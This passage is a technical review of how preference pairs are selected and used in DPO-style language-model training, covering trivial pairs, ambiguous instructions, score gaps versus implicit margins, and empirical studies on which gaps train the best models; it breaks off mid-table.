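# Trivial Pairs and Ambiguous Instructions in Preference Data for Language Models

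## How are pairs of responses used to train a language model?

Preference learning is a stage in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Before it begins, a model has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and has usually also learned to imitate sample answers to instructions. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that preference learning largely adds style and human preferences that are hard to quantify. The training data consists of preference pairs, each with two responses to the same instruction and a label that marks the better one. Such comparisons became popular partly because they are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

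At first, people labelled the pairs. Now, according to Lambert, most popular datasets are synthetic, meaning that a strong language model rates the outputs of other models. Cost explains much of the change. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a synthetic pair costs one to two cents, including generating the text, and a human-labelled pair about $1.30. When they trained models for general helpfulness, synthetic data did at least as well as human-labelled data at every budget where they tested both, up to $1,000.

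Suppose a user writes "Tell me about Mercury" and a model produces four responses: a good essay on the planet, a good essay on the metal, a short correct reply about the planet, and some garbled text. The planet essay and the garbled text form a trivial pair. The label is right, but the essay is so much better that the model probably ranks the two correctly already and has little to learn from the label. The instruction is also ambiguous. Nothing in it makes the planet essay better than the metal essay, so a label that favours either one is arbitrary. Labels can also be wrong when an instruction is too difficult, because a scorer that cannot check the answers may mark the worse one as better.

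### Sampling and scoring the responses

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same instruction can produce different responses. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Responses are called on-policy if the model being trained wrote them and off-policy if another model did.

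An automated scorer then rates the responses. One common kind is the reward model, a language model with a small extra layer that turns an instruction and a response into a single number. Developers train it on existing preference pairs, and they need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

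Here x is the instruction, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, r is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that someone prefers y₁ to y₂. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model so that the labels in its data become as probable as possible. With invented scores, the Mercury responses come out like this:

| Response | Score | Probability of preferring the planet essay to it |
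|---|---|---|
| Planet essay | 2.0 | – |
| Metal essay | 1.8 | 0.55 |
| Short correct reply | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Garbled text | −4.0 | 0.998 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to all four scores would leave every probability unchanged, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that the added constant can even differ between instructions. A score of 2.0 therefore means little until it is compared with the score of another response to the same instruction.

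The model also assumes that each response has one underlying score, which fits "Tell me about Mercury" badly. If half the readers are astronomers who firmly want the planet and half are chemists who firmly want the metal, the formula can at best give a probability near one half, the same as it gives for two nearly identical essays.

The other kind of scorer is the LLM judge, a general language model given its grading task in words. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three formats, in which the judge compares two answers, grades a single answer, or grades with a reference solution. Developers often add safeguards against noise. Banerjee and colleagues, for instance, had their judge vote 32 times on each pair, shuffled the order of the two responses, and took the majority.

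It is unclear which kind of scorer produces better training data. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a leading reward model with an LLM judge. On RewardBench, a test of how often a scorer picks the response known to be better, the reward model scored 94.3 and the judge 84.0. But the model trained on the judge's labels scored 1.4 points higher on average across the paper's benchmarks. This is only one comparison between two scorers, but it suggests that accuracy on such a test is an imperfect guide to the value of a scorer's labels.

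### Choosing the pair

Four scored responses can form six different pairs. The conventional method, as Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, is to sample N responses, score them all, use the highest-scoring one as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response, and discard the rest. N is often 5. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) used five responses per instruction, sampled at a temperature of 0.8, and later researchers have widely copied this version.

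The recipe is appealing because scores contain errors, and an error is least likely to reverse the order of the two responses that are furthest apart. But choosing the widest gap also tends to select trivial pairs, such as the planet essay and the garbled text in the Mercury example. Sampling more responses widens the gap. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 5 responses are about 2.3 standard deviations apart on average, and the best and worst of 200 are about 5.5 apart.

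Most of the instructions in this research come from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which gathered 63,967 instructions from six public collections. For each instruction, the researchers drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to much weaker systems such as Alpaca-7B, and collected 255,864 responses in total. GPT-4 then scored the four responses to each instruction together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers deliberately used models of mixed ability so that the four responses would differ widely in quality.

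Later researchers use UltraFeedback in two ways. Some train on the original responses, which are off-policy. Others keep only the instructions and have the model being trained write new responses, which a scorer then rates. Meng and colleagues did both. Two experiments "on UltraFeedback" may therefore use the same instructions but have no responses in common.

### The training step

The older way to use preference pairs has two stages: fit a reward model to them, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a single stage can pursue the same objective. Their method, direct preference optimization or DPO, minimises this loss, averaged over all pairs:

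$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The chosen response is y_w (for "winner") and the rejected one is y_l (for "loser"). π_θ(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y after instruction x, where θ is the set of parameters that training changes. π_ref(y) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The shift s(y) is therefore the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of y, or lowered it if s(y) is negative. The constant β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference.

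The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a substitution. For any reward r, the language model that best balances high reward against drift satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, s(y) + C(x)$$

where s(y) is the shift for that best model and C(x) depends on the instruction alone. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same instruction, so C(x), which is very hard to compute, cancels. What remains, β s(y), is an "implicit reward", which anyone can compute from the two models' probabilities.

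The quantity inside σ is the implicit margin. At the start the model and its reference are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose that with β = 0.1 training raises the log-probability of the planet essay by 5 and lowers that of the garbled text by 15. The margin is then 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the loss is about 0.13. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of the essay had fallen by 5 and that of the garbled text by 25. Lambert reports that DPO often does lower the probability of both responses, the rejected one by more. As the margin grows, the pair has less effect on the model, which is the underlying problem with trivial pairs.

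The scorer's numbers determine which response is chosen but do not appear in the loss, so DPO treats a pair with a score gap of 0.2 exactly like a pair with a gap of 6. The label also does not record *why* one response is better. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) stresses that two outputs can differ in many respects, some of them irrelevant to the preference. For example, the planet essay and the garbled text differ in length, grammar, topic and accuracy.

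Of DPO's many variants, SimPO, by Meng and colleagues, appears most often in this literature. It drops the reference model, uses the average log-probability per token as the implicit reward, and requires the chosen response's reward to exceed the rejected response's by a set margin. Reinforcement learning still performs slightly better in several comparisons that Lambert cites, but developers of leading models still use DPO and its variants extensively because they are simple.

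### Three different gaps

A good deal of later disagreement comes from using one word, "margin", for different things.

The *quality gap* is the real difference in quality between the two responses. Nobody observes it; Rafailov and colleagues write of a latent reward "which we do not have access to". Where an instruction has two readings, it is doubtful that a single such reward exists. The *score gap* is the difference between the scores an automated scorer assigns to the two responses, which is 6.0 for the planet essay and the garbled text. It estimates the quality gap, with error, and does not change during training unless someone rescores the data. The *implicit margin* depends on the model being trained. It is 0 for every pair at the start of training and changes with each update.

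In theory, a language model that had perfectly optimised the reward model's scores would have an implicit margin equal to the score gap on every pair. Before that point, the two can differ widely. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reward model scored one response 6.2 higher, while the language model's implicit reward was 5.5 higher for the other. The reward model had given the higher score to an incorrect answer. Someone looking only at the score gap would take this for an unusually clear preference, and the implicit margin alone would make it look like a pair the model had badly misjudged and a priority for training.

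Researchers nonetheless often measure the score gap and draw conclusions about the implicit margin. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) use reward-model scores as proxies for quality and explicitly state that their interpretation assumes the scores preserve the order and trends of DPO's implicit rewards. The case above shows that this assumption can fail for a single pair, though it may still hold well enough on average.

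The vocabulary for trivial pairs is also unsettled, and "preference triviality" is not an established term. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, write that preference decisions "become trivial" when the scores of the responses vary widely, and He and colleagues warn against "noisy or trivial comparisons". Other papers refer to easy pairs or sort pairs by margin, as *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) does. "Uninformative" can mean nearly the opposite of trivial. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses it for pairs with little measured influence on training and judges these likely to be noisy or ambiguous.

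### Measuring the trained model

Three benchmarks supply most of the results in this field, and LLM judges score all three.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions typical of what users ask a chatbot. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares the model's response with one from a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and the model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its response. Long answers inflated this number. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) moved the baseline model's own win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking it to be concise or detailed. They correct for this with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty. Setting the length difference to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% in the same test.

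Arena-Hard uses harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) began with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity, the absence of ambiguity. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and sampled the final 500 from the rest. A judge compares each response with one from an older version of GPT-4, in both orders. "Tell me about Mercury" would be unlikely to pass the filter, so a high Arena-Hard score is weak evidence about how a model handles unclear requests.

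MT-Bench is the smallest, with 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. A GPT-4 judge usually rates each answer from 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that grading answers one at a time may miss subtle differences between two models.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgments matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. In a small check on 50 helpfulness comparisons, Banerjee and colleagues found that a newer judge agreed with two human annotators 72% and 76% of the time, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other (80%). The larger worry is that one automated scorer labels the training pairs and another evaluates the trained model. If both give higher scores to long or confident answers, a model can raise its win rate by learning to write such answers, and the length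 correction adjusts only for length.

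## Why can an obvious preference teach a model so little?

A trivial pair can teach a model little, even though its label is almost certainly correct, for three reasons. The label adds little information because anyone with a rough idea of the two responses could have predicted it. During DPO training, the pair loses influence once the model has separated the two responses. The model can also separate them by a crude feature such as grammar, without learning anything about finer quality. Each of these mechanisms works only under certain conditions, and people often overstate the loss of influence.

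### How much information a label carries

Information theory measures an answer by how hard it was to predict. If one of two outcomes has probability p, learning the outcome yields on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, p depends only on the gap between the two underlying scores:

| Gap | Probability that the better response wins | Information in the label (bits) |
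|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.025 |

In the Mercury example, the planet essay and the garbled text were 6 apart, so about forty labels on pairs like this carry as much information as one label on an evenly matched pair. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, use the same entropy calculation to argue that pairs with small gaps are the most valuable for training.

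The figures are only an upper limit on what a label can teach, though. If two responses are equally good, the label is random, so it carries a full bit but no information about quality. Learning depends on how much the label reduces uncertainty about which response is better. Suppose a learner knows that one response is better by 4 but has no idea which one. The learner then has 1 bit of uncertainty about the label. Knowing which response is better would reduce this to 0.13 bits, so the label provides 0.87 bits of information about quality. With a gap of 1, the same calculation gives 0.16 bits, and with a gap of 0 it gives zero.

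When two responses differ widely in quality, the label is therefore uninformative only if the model already ranks the better one higher. It surely does when one is an essay and the other is garbled text, but it may not when both are fluent mathematical proofs and one contains a fatal error.

### How DPO weights each pair

The information argument applies to any learner. The argument about influence is specific to the DPO loss and follows from differentiating it. Write u for the implicit margin, β[s(y_w) − s(y_l)], so that the loss on one pair is −log σ(u). The derivative of log σ(u) is 1 − σ(u), which equals σ(−u). The reference model is frozen and contributes nothing to the derivative, so the chain rule gives

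$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The bracket sets the direction, which raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−u) is the pair's weight. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.27 at 1, 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. If the model has moved the wrong way and the margin is −2, the weight is 0.88.

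DPO thus concentrates on pairs that the model currently gets wrong and largely ignores those it has already separated. This weighting helps keep the method stable. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without it, the language model could degenerate. The drawback is that a pair at a margin of 4 has about one twenty-eighth of its original weight.

A pair's influence depends on the size of the bracket as well as the weight. When two responses are nearly identical, the two gradients inside the bracket almost cancel, so even a weight of 0.5 produces a tiny update. Qi and colleagues write out both factors but analyse only the weight, and conclude that smaller gaps yield larger gradients. That follows only if the bracket is about the same size for every pair, which seems doubtful when the responses in some pairs are nearly identical and those in others have almost nothing in common.

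### A trivial pair starts with full weight

Trivial pairs produce a non-negligible gradient at the start of DPO. Every implicit margin is then 0, so every pair has a weight of 0.5, whether it compares the planet essay with garbled text or with the metal essay.

DPO at first gives a pair full weight even if the model already strongly favours the chosen response, because the margin measures only the change since training began. The 2024 paper *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* examined pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic that records human preferences between chatbot replies. In the pairs that were easy to learn, the chosen response was generally unambiguously better, and the reference model already ranked the two correctly.

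The claim that trivial pairs have little influence therefore also depends on the premise that a large score gap soon becomes a large implicit margin. Lee and colleagues state this premise in *Instruction Quality Matters*, which argues that poor instructions produce too many trivial pairs. They write that when the rejected response is trivially poor, "as training progresses, such pairs are likely to attain a large implicit margin". Their appendix states the condition explicitly, saying that the weight approaches zero when a large quality gap "is reflected in the learned preference margin". The premise is plausible, but it concerns how training unfolds and does not follow from the loss.

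As a toy example, suppose each visit to a pair raises its margin by a constant times its current weight, and that the constant is 4 for a trivial pair and 0.4 for a close one. Over four visits, the trivial pair's weight goes 0.50, 0.12, 0.08, 0.06, while the close pair's goes 0.50, 0.45, 0.41, 0.37. The trivial pair therefore has little effect after the first visit.

Real training runs often use each pair only a few times. Lee and colleagues made three passes through the data with one model, Llama-3-8B, and a single pass with another, Mistral-7B. In a single pass, a pair can lose influence before it is used only through what the model has learned from other pairs. This is likely for garbled text, since a model that has learned to avoid it in response to one instruction will probably avoid it in response to others. Trivial pairs that come up early would then have full influence and later ones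 very little. If a dataset contained only a few trivial pairs, or if each was bad in its own way, their influence might never fall much.

The same premise matters for the method of Qi and colleagues, who select pairs with small implicit margins. They compute those margins with a model that has already been through preference training, then use the selected pairs to train a separate model, for which every pair starts at a margin of 0. The gradient formula therefore supports the method only if the same pairs tend to be easy for both models.

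### Learning the wrong distinction

Trivial pairs have full weight early on, so what the model learns from them also matters. Any one difference between the planet essay and the garbled text, such as grammar, is enough to tell them apart. If a rejected response is in the wrong language, the language alone is enough. DPO rewards the model for widening the margin, however the model does it.

In a simple example, the reward is a weighted sum of two features, fluency and accuracy, and both weights start at zero. The planet essay scores 5 points higher than the garbled text on fluency and 1 point higher on accuracy. Each update changes a feature's weight in proportion to the difference in that feature, so the fluency weight grows five times as fast as the accuracy weight. When the reward margin between the two texts reaches 4, the fluency weight is 0.77, the accuracy weight is 0.15, and fluency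 accounts for 96% of the margin.

When this reward scores two equally fluent answers, one a point more accurate than the other, the margin is 0.15 and the implied probability of preferring the more accurate answer is only 0.54. If the less accurate answer is also a point more fluent, it gets the higher reward. Further training on the original pair would do little to correct this, because at a margin of 4 the pair's weight in training has fallen to 0.02. If the pair had differed only in accuracy, by one point, a margin of 4 would have required an accuracy weight of 4.

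A language model has far more features than this calculation includes, and it does not simply add them up. It also starts with considerable knowledge about what makes an answer accurate. The calculation therefore shows how a shortcut can arise, but not how often one does.

The nearest evidence comes from *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024), which used DPO to train the final layer of Llama-2-7B to take on various personas. The model saw a statement, such as one about treating people with kindness, and learned to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it would say it. Each persona had 500 statements that fitted it and 500 that did not. The model's internal representations of the two groups were far apart for some personas, such as agreeableness, and close together for others, such as belief in total utilitarianism.

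The loss fell faster for personas whose statements were easier to distinguish. When Im and Li trained two personas at once, the one with higher priority under their theory improved faster, and the difference was larger when the priorities were further apart. They also proved that, in this setting, the first DPO update points along the average of the personas' difference vectors, each of which runs from the mean of the statements that don't fit the persona to the mean of those that do. A persona with a longer vector therefore has more influence on the direction of that update.

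If this carries over to ordinary preference data, easily separated pairs would steer the model early in training. But this is an analogy, because the two responses in the experiment were always "Yes" and "No", and only the statements in the instructions varied. A direct test would train a model on trivial pairs and then check whether it could rank two fluent answers that differ only in accuracy.

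The scorer may add to the problem. Lee and colleagues note that reward models have known biases towards length, style and surface fluency. A method that selects pairs with the widest score gap may therefore select pairs that differ mostly in these ways, even when both responses are readable.

### Margins that grow without limit

The weight of a separated pair becomes small but never reaches zero, so DPO has no natural stopping point for a pair whose label always favors the same response. The loss −log σ(u) keeps falling as u rises.

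If labels disagreed, training would stop widening the margin at some point. For example, if 80% of people prefer one response and the data reflect this, the pushes in the two directions balance when σ(u) = 0.8, at a margin of log 4, or about 1.39. In general, the best margin is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the preference, and it is infinite when p is 1, a result restated by Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. But preference datasets commonly record only one comparison for each instruction. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that it is then easy to infer wrongly that p is 1.

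Researchers at Google DeepMind raised this as an overfitting problem soon after DPO appeared. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed that when labels always favour the same response in a pair, the optimal model gives the rejected response zero probability, whatever the value of β, the constant meant to keep the model near its reference. They suggested that the older two-stage method suffers less because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

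Their remedy, called IPO, replaces the DPO loss with a squared error:

$$\Big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With β = 0.1, the target for the difference in shifts is 5, so IPO would pull the difference of 20 in the earlier worked example back toward 5. Multiplying the target by β gives an implicit margin of 0.5 for every pair. IPO keeps margins from growing without limit, but like DPO, it uses the same target for a trivial pair as for a close one.

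Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible actions and no language model. In these problems, DPO drove the probability of a consistently winning action to 1 at every strength of regularisation they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference when the regularisation was strong.

Later papers found problems with IPO. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) found that training on HH-RLHF with either DPO or IPO significantly reduced performance on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proved that a model can satisfy the IPO objective and still drift without bound from its reference model, by moving probability to responses that never appear in the comparisons. IPO remains useful to theorists. *How Sampling Shapes LLM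 Alignment* (2026) bases its analysis on IPO because the optimal model has an explicit formula.

The margin for a trivial pair has no upper limit, but its growth slows sharply as the weight falls. If a margin rises at a rate equal to its weight, it takes about 8 units of time to reach 2, 58 to reach 4 and 408 to reach 6, so an ordinary training run will probably stop long before the margin becomes extreme. Near-certainty is also the right conclusion for a trivial pair, and the harm is that training moves the model further from its reference for little benefit. With an ambiguous instruction, a single label still pushes the margin towards infinity, even if readers split evenly between the planet essay and the metal essay and the right margin is therefore 0.

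### When large margins help

Large gaps, which have looked like a disadvantage so far, play a more favourable role in a theoretical analysis first released in February 2026. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) studied how accurately a scorer trained on a limited number of comparisons will rank new pairs. Their "margin" is the difference between two responses in the target score, the score that training is supposed to recover. This is close to the quality gap and is not DPO's implicit margin.

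Their starting point is simple. A learned scorer ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the gap itself. An error of 0.5 cannot reverse two responses that are 2 apart, but it can reverse two that are 0.3 apart. From this they prove that, with high probability,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \sup_{k>0}\Big[\Pr\big(|\Delta^*| \ge k\big) - \frac{D\,C}{k^2\lambda}\Big]$$

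where Δ* is the true gap between two randomly drawn test responses. D is a constant, and C shrinks with more training data and grows with the complexity of the scorer. λ is a quantity they call connectivity. If most test pairs are far apart, one can choose a large k and the penalty on the right becomes small. Doubling k cuts it to a quarter.

The gaps in the formula belong to the pairs on which the scorer is *tested*, so the result does not show that training on trivial pairs is efficient. Large gaps help because rough estimates are then good enough. Pukdee and colleagues advise collecting data that produce both large margins and high connectivity, but concede that how to increase the margin in practice is unclear, since nobody observes the target score.

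Trivial pairs affect connectivity, which compares how much two candidate scorers can disagree on the training pairs with how much they can disagree on the test responses, in the worst case. If connectivity is low, two scorers can almost agree on the training pairs and then rank new responses very differently. The shortcut problem is a special case of this. On pairs that differ only in fluency, a scorer that measures only fluency is indistinguishable from one that also measures accuracy.

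Simulations with 16 artificial items supported both parts of the theory. Spreading the target scores evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy, mostly when training data were scarce and mostly on the closest pairs. Pukdee and colleagues then varied how they drew the rejected responses. Connectivity was 3.28 with uniform sampling and peaked at 3.97 with a slight tilt towards low-scoring responses. It fell to 0.03 when that tilt was extreme, and to 0.006 with an equally extreme tilt towards high-scoring responses. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. All the target scores lay between −1 and 1, so no pair was as lopsided as an essay and garbled text.

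The proof also contains a version of the information problem. The bound on estimation error is inversely proportional to σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B)), where B is the largest score the scorer can give in either direction. This constant is 0.105 when score gaps can reach 2 and 0.018 when they can reach 4, so this factor alone makes the guarantee about six times weaker. The logistic curve is nearly flat at large gaps, so labels there provide little information about the exact size of the gap. This is a worst-case bound, so actual learning may not slow down as much.

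Pukdee and colleagues also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets. They tested all four on UltraFeedback pairs that a separate reward model had relabelled:

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

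SHP produced the smallest margins but beat two datasets with larger ones, which fits the claim that margin alone is not enough. UltraFeedback did best, with the largest margins and fairly high connectivity. But it was also tested on its own kind of data, and with only four datasets it is hard to separate that advantage from the effect of margin or connectivity.

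## Which gap between the two responses trains the best model?

In theory, very large and very small gaps both have drawbacks. Several research groups have trained the same model on pairs with different gaps to compare the results. Very small gaps did worse than moderate ones in every experiment that separated the two. The results for large gaps conflict, partly because other things change along with the gap.

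### Best against worst, with more and more samples

Xiao and colleagues first tested the conventional best-versus-worst method. They used two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and two base models they had fine-tuned on sample conversations. Each model answered UltraFeedback instructions between 5 and 200 times, and a reward model scored the answers.

Drawing more samples did not reliably produce a better model, even though the best of 200 responses is usually better than the best of 5. The length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 45.2% with 5 samples to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400, while the training loss reached lower values. Among the other models, one also declined, one improved slightly before declining, and one fluctuated.

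For each instruction, the researchers then took the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of 200 responses, along with the ones scoring closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations (SDs) above and below it. They trained all four models on each of the 21 possible pairings of these seven positions. The rejected response that worked best was usually the one 2 SDs below the mean, not the lowest-scoring one.

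Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.18% when the chosen response was 2 standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one was 2 below, about 3 points more than with the usual five-sample recipe. It reached only 34.63% when the rejected response was instead 1 standard deviation above the mean. That was still well above its 23.75% before preference training, so training on the close pairs still helped.

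The best gap here is still large, at 4 SDs, compared with about 2.3 between the best and worst of five responses. A follow-up on the same model with 400 samples gives more detail. The approximate gap in SDs is in brackets, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution, which puts the highest of 400 about 3 SDs above the mean.

| Rejected response | Win rate when the chosen response is the highest | Win rate when the chosen response is 2 SDs above the mean |
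|---|---|---|
| 2 SDs above the mean | 28.4% (1) | – |
| 1 SD above | 42.3% (2) | 35.2% (1) |
| At the mean | 48.2% (3) | 46.8% (2) |
| 1 SD below | 48.3% (4) | 48.4% (3) |
| 2 SDs below | 49.1% (5) | 50.7% (4) |
| Lowest | 42.0% (6) | 39.4% (5) |

In the middle column, any rejected response from the mean to 2 SDs below it works about equally well. The "sweet spot" is therefore broad, and the result depends mainly on avoiding the close pairs at the top of the table and the lowest response at the bottom.

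Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop at the bottom to saturation. The expected gap between the best and worst of n responses grows roughly as 2√(2 log n) SDs, and they argue that at large gaps the learning signal fades and the model overfits to outliers. This argument treats the score gap as if it were the implicit margin, and it fits the table poorly. Two pairings have a gap of about 5 SDs, but the one that uses the lowest response scored 39.4% and the other scored 49.1%.

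The lowest-scoring responses therefore seem to cause the problem. A response 2 SDs below the mean is roughly the ninth-lowest of 400, so replacing the very worst response with the ninth-worst raised the win rate by 7 to 11 points. The very worst might be broken or truncated text, or a decent answer that the reward model badly misjudged, but the win rates don't show which.

Xiao and colleagues also tried rejected responses 3 and 4 SDs below the mean, and the resulting models did about as badly as the one trained with the lowest responses. This adds little, because the training sets probably shared most of their pairs. In a normal distribution, about three-quarters of samples of 200 contain nothing more than 3 SDs below the mean, and then the response closest to that point is the lowest one. The win rates ranged from 43.1% to 44.1%, which suggests how much results can vary between nearly identical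 datasets.

The researchers instead used the highest-scoring of all n responses as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring of a random five as the rejected one. Win rates then rose for all four models as n increased from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. More sampling therefore helps if it improves the chosen response without making the rejected one worse.

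*Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) suggests another limit on sampling. It shows theoretically that the learned margin between two responses grows faster with the number of samples when more of the model's probability lies between them in the ranking. Extra samples therefore widen the margin least for pairs ranked close together, such as a correct solution and a plausible wrong one, even though these distinctions can matter most.

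### Gaps on a scale from 0 to 9

He and colleagues found that pairs with large gaps trained much worse models. They started from Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from sample answers but not yet from preferences. Most of their experiments used instructions from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. For each instruction, they gathered four responses from the model itself and four from other open models. An LLM judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave each response a whole-number score from 0 to 9. They trained with DPO for one pass and averaged the results over AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and three other benchmarks that include mathematics, coding and real user queries.

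The gap test compared datasets of similar size built from pairs with a gap of 1, a gap of 2 or 3, and a gap of 4 or more. Models trained on gaps of 2 or 3 scored an average of 1.29 points higher than those trained on a gap of 1, and 5.42 points higher than those trained on gaps of 4 or more. On Arena-Hard, they led by only 0.2 points and 11.8 points, respectively. Gaps of 2 or 3 also gave the best results when a second judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored the responses.

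They next held the distribution of gaps constant and varied the score of the chosen response. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 beat training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or lower by 9.35 points on average, and by 17.1 on Arena-Hard. This effect was larger than any in the gap test. One likely reason is that the model's own responses averaged 6.69, so a chosen response that scores 6 or lower is worse than what the model typically writes. Training on it may teach the model to write worse responses.

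The gap mattered much less when He and colleagues improved a realistic dataset one step at a time. They kept it at 14,000 pairs and averaged five of the benchmarks:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 34.03 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 40.37 |
| Judge scores each response on its own | 42.15 |
| Also use moderate gaps | 42.60 |
| Also require high-scoring responses | 43.96 |
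| Also mix the model's responses with other models' | 44.61 |
| Also use instructions with low score variance | 45.68 |

The gap rule added 0.45 points, and the rule about high scores added 1.36 (the paper's text gives 1.6). With the gap rule, scores rose on MT-Bench and LiveBench, fell on WildBench and the Eurus tests, and stayed the same on Arena-Hard.

The makeup of the datasets helps explain the difference between 5.42 and 0.45. The gap test compared moderate gaps with a dataset containing only large ones, which nobody would normally build from these scores. Gaps of 0 and 1 were the most common in the data, and larger gaps were progressively rarer, so the gap rule probably replaced mostly gaps of 1, which were only 1.29 points worse.

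A more recent study also found that requiring a larger gap made little difference. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for three rounds, with fresh responses in each round. The candidates included a response from GPT-4o, a stronger model, which also rated every candidate from 0 to 6. As the minimum gap between ratings rose from 1 to 5, the length-controlled win rate stayed between 36.60% and 38.99% and was highest at a minimum of 3.

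That range is too narrow to identify a best setting. Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration once, and they report a standard error of up to 1.9 points on the uncorrected win rate for a single evaluation. Setting a minimum gap is also a weak intervention, because neighbouring settings can share many pairs. A minimum of 1, for example, still admits pairs with gaps of 3, 4 or 5.

### Small gaps when the labels are right

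Small gaps may give poor results because the scorer more often gets the order wrong. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain their own results this way in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*. Their method uses instructions with several constraints. If the chosen response breaks a constraint, the method reverses it so that the response satisfies the whole instruction. For example, "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words".

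They measured the gap as the number of constraints on which the two responses differed, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 pairs at a time:

| Gap in constraints | SysBench: constraints satisfied | Multi-IF: accuracy on the first turn |
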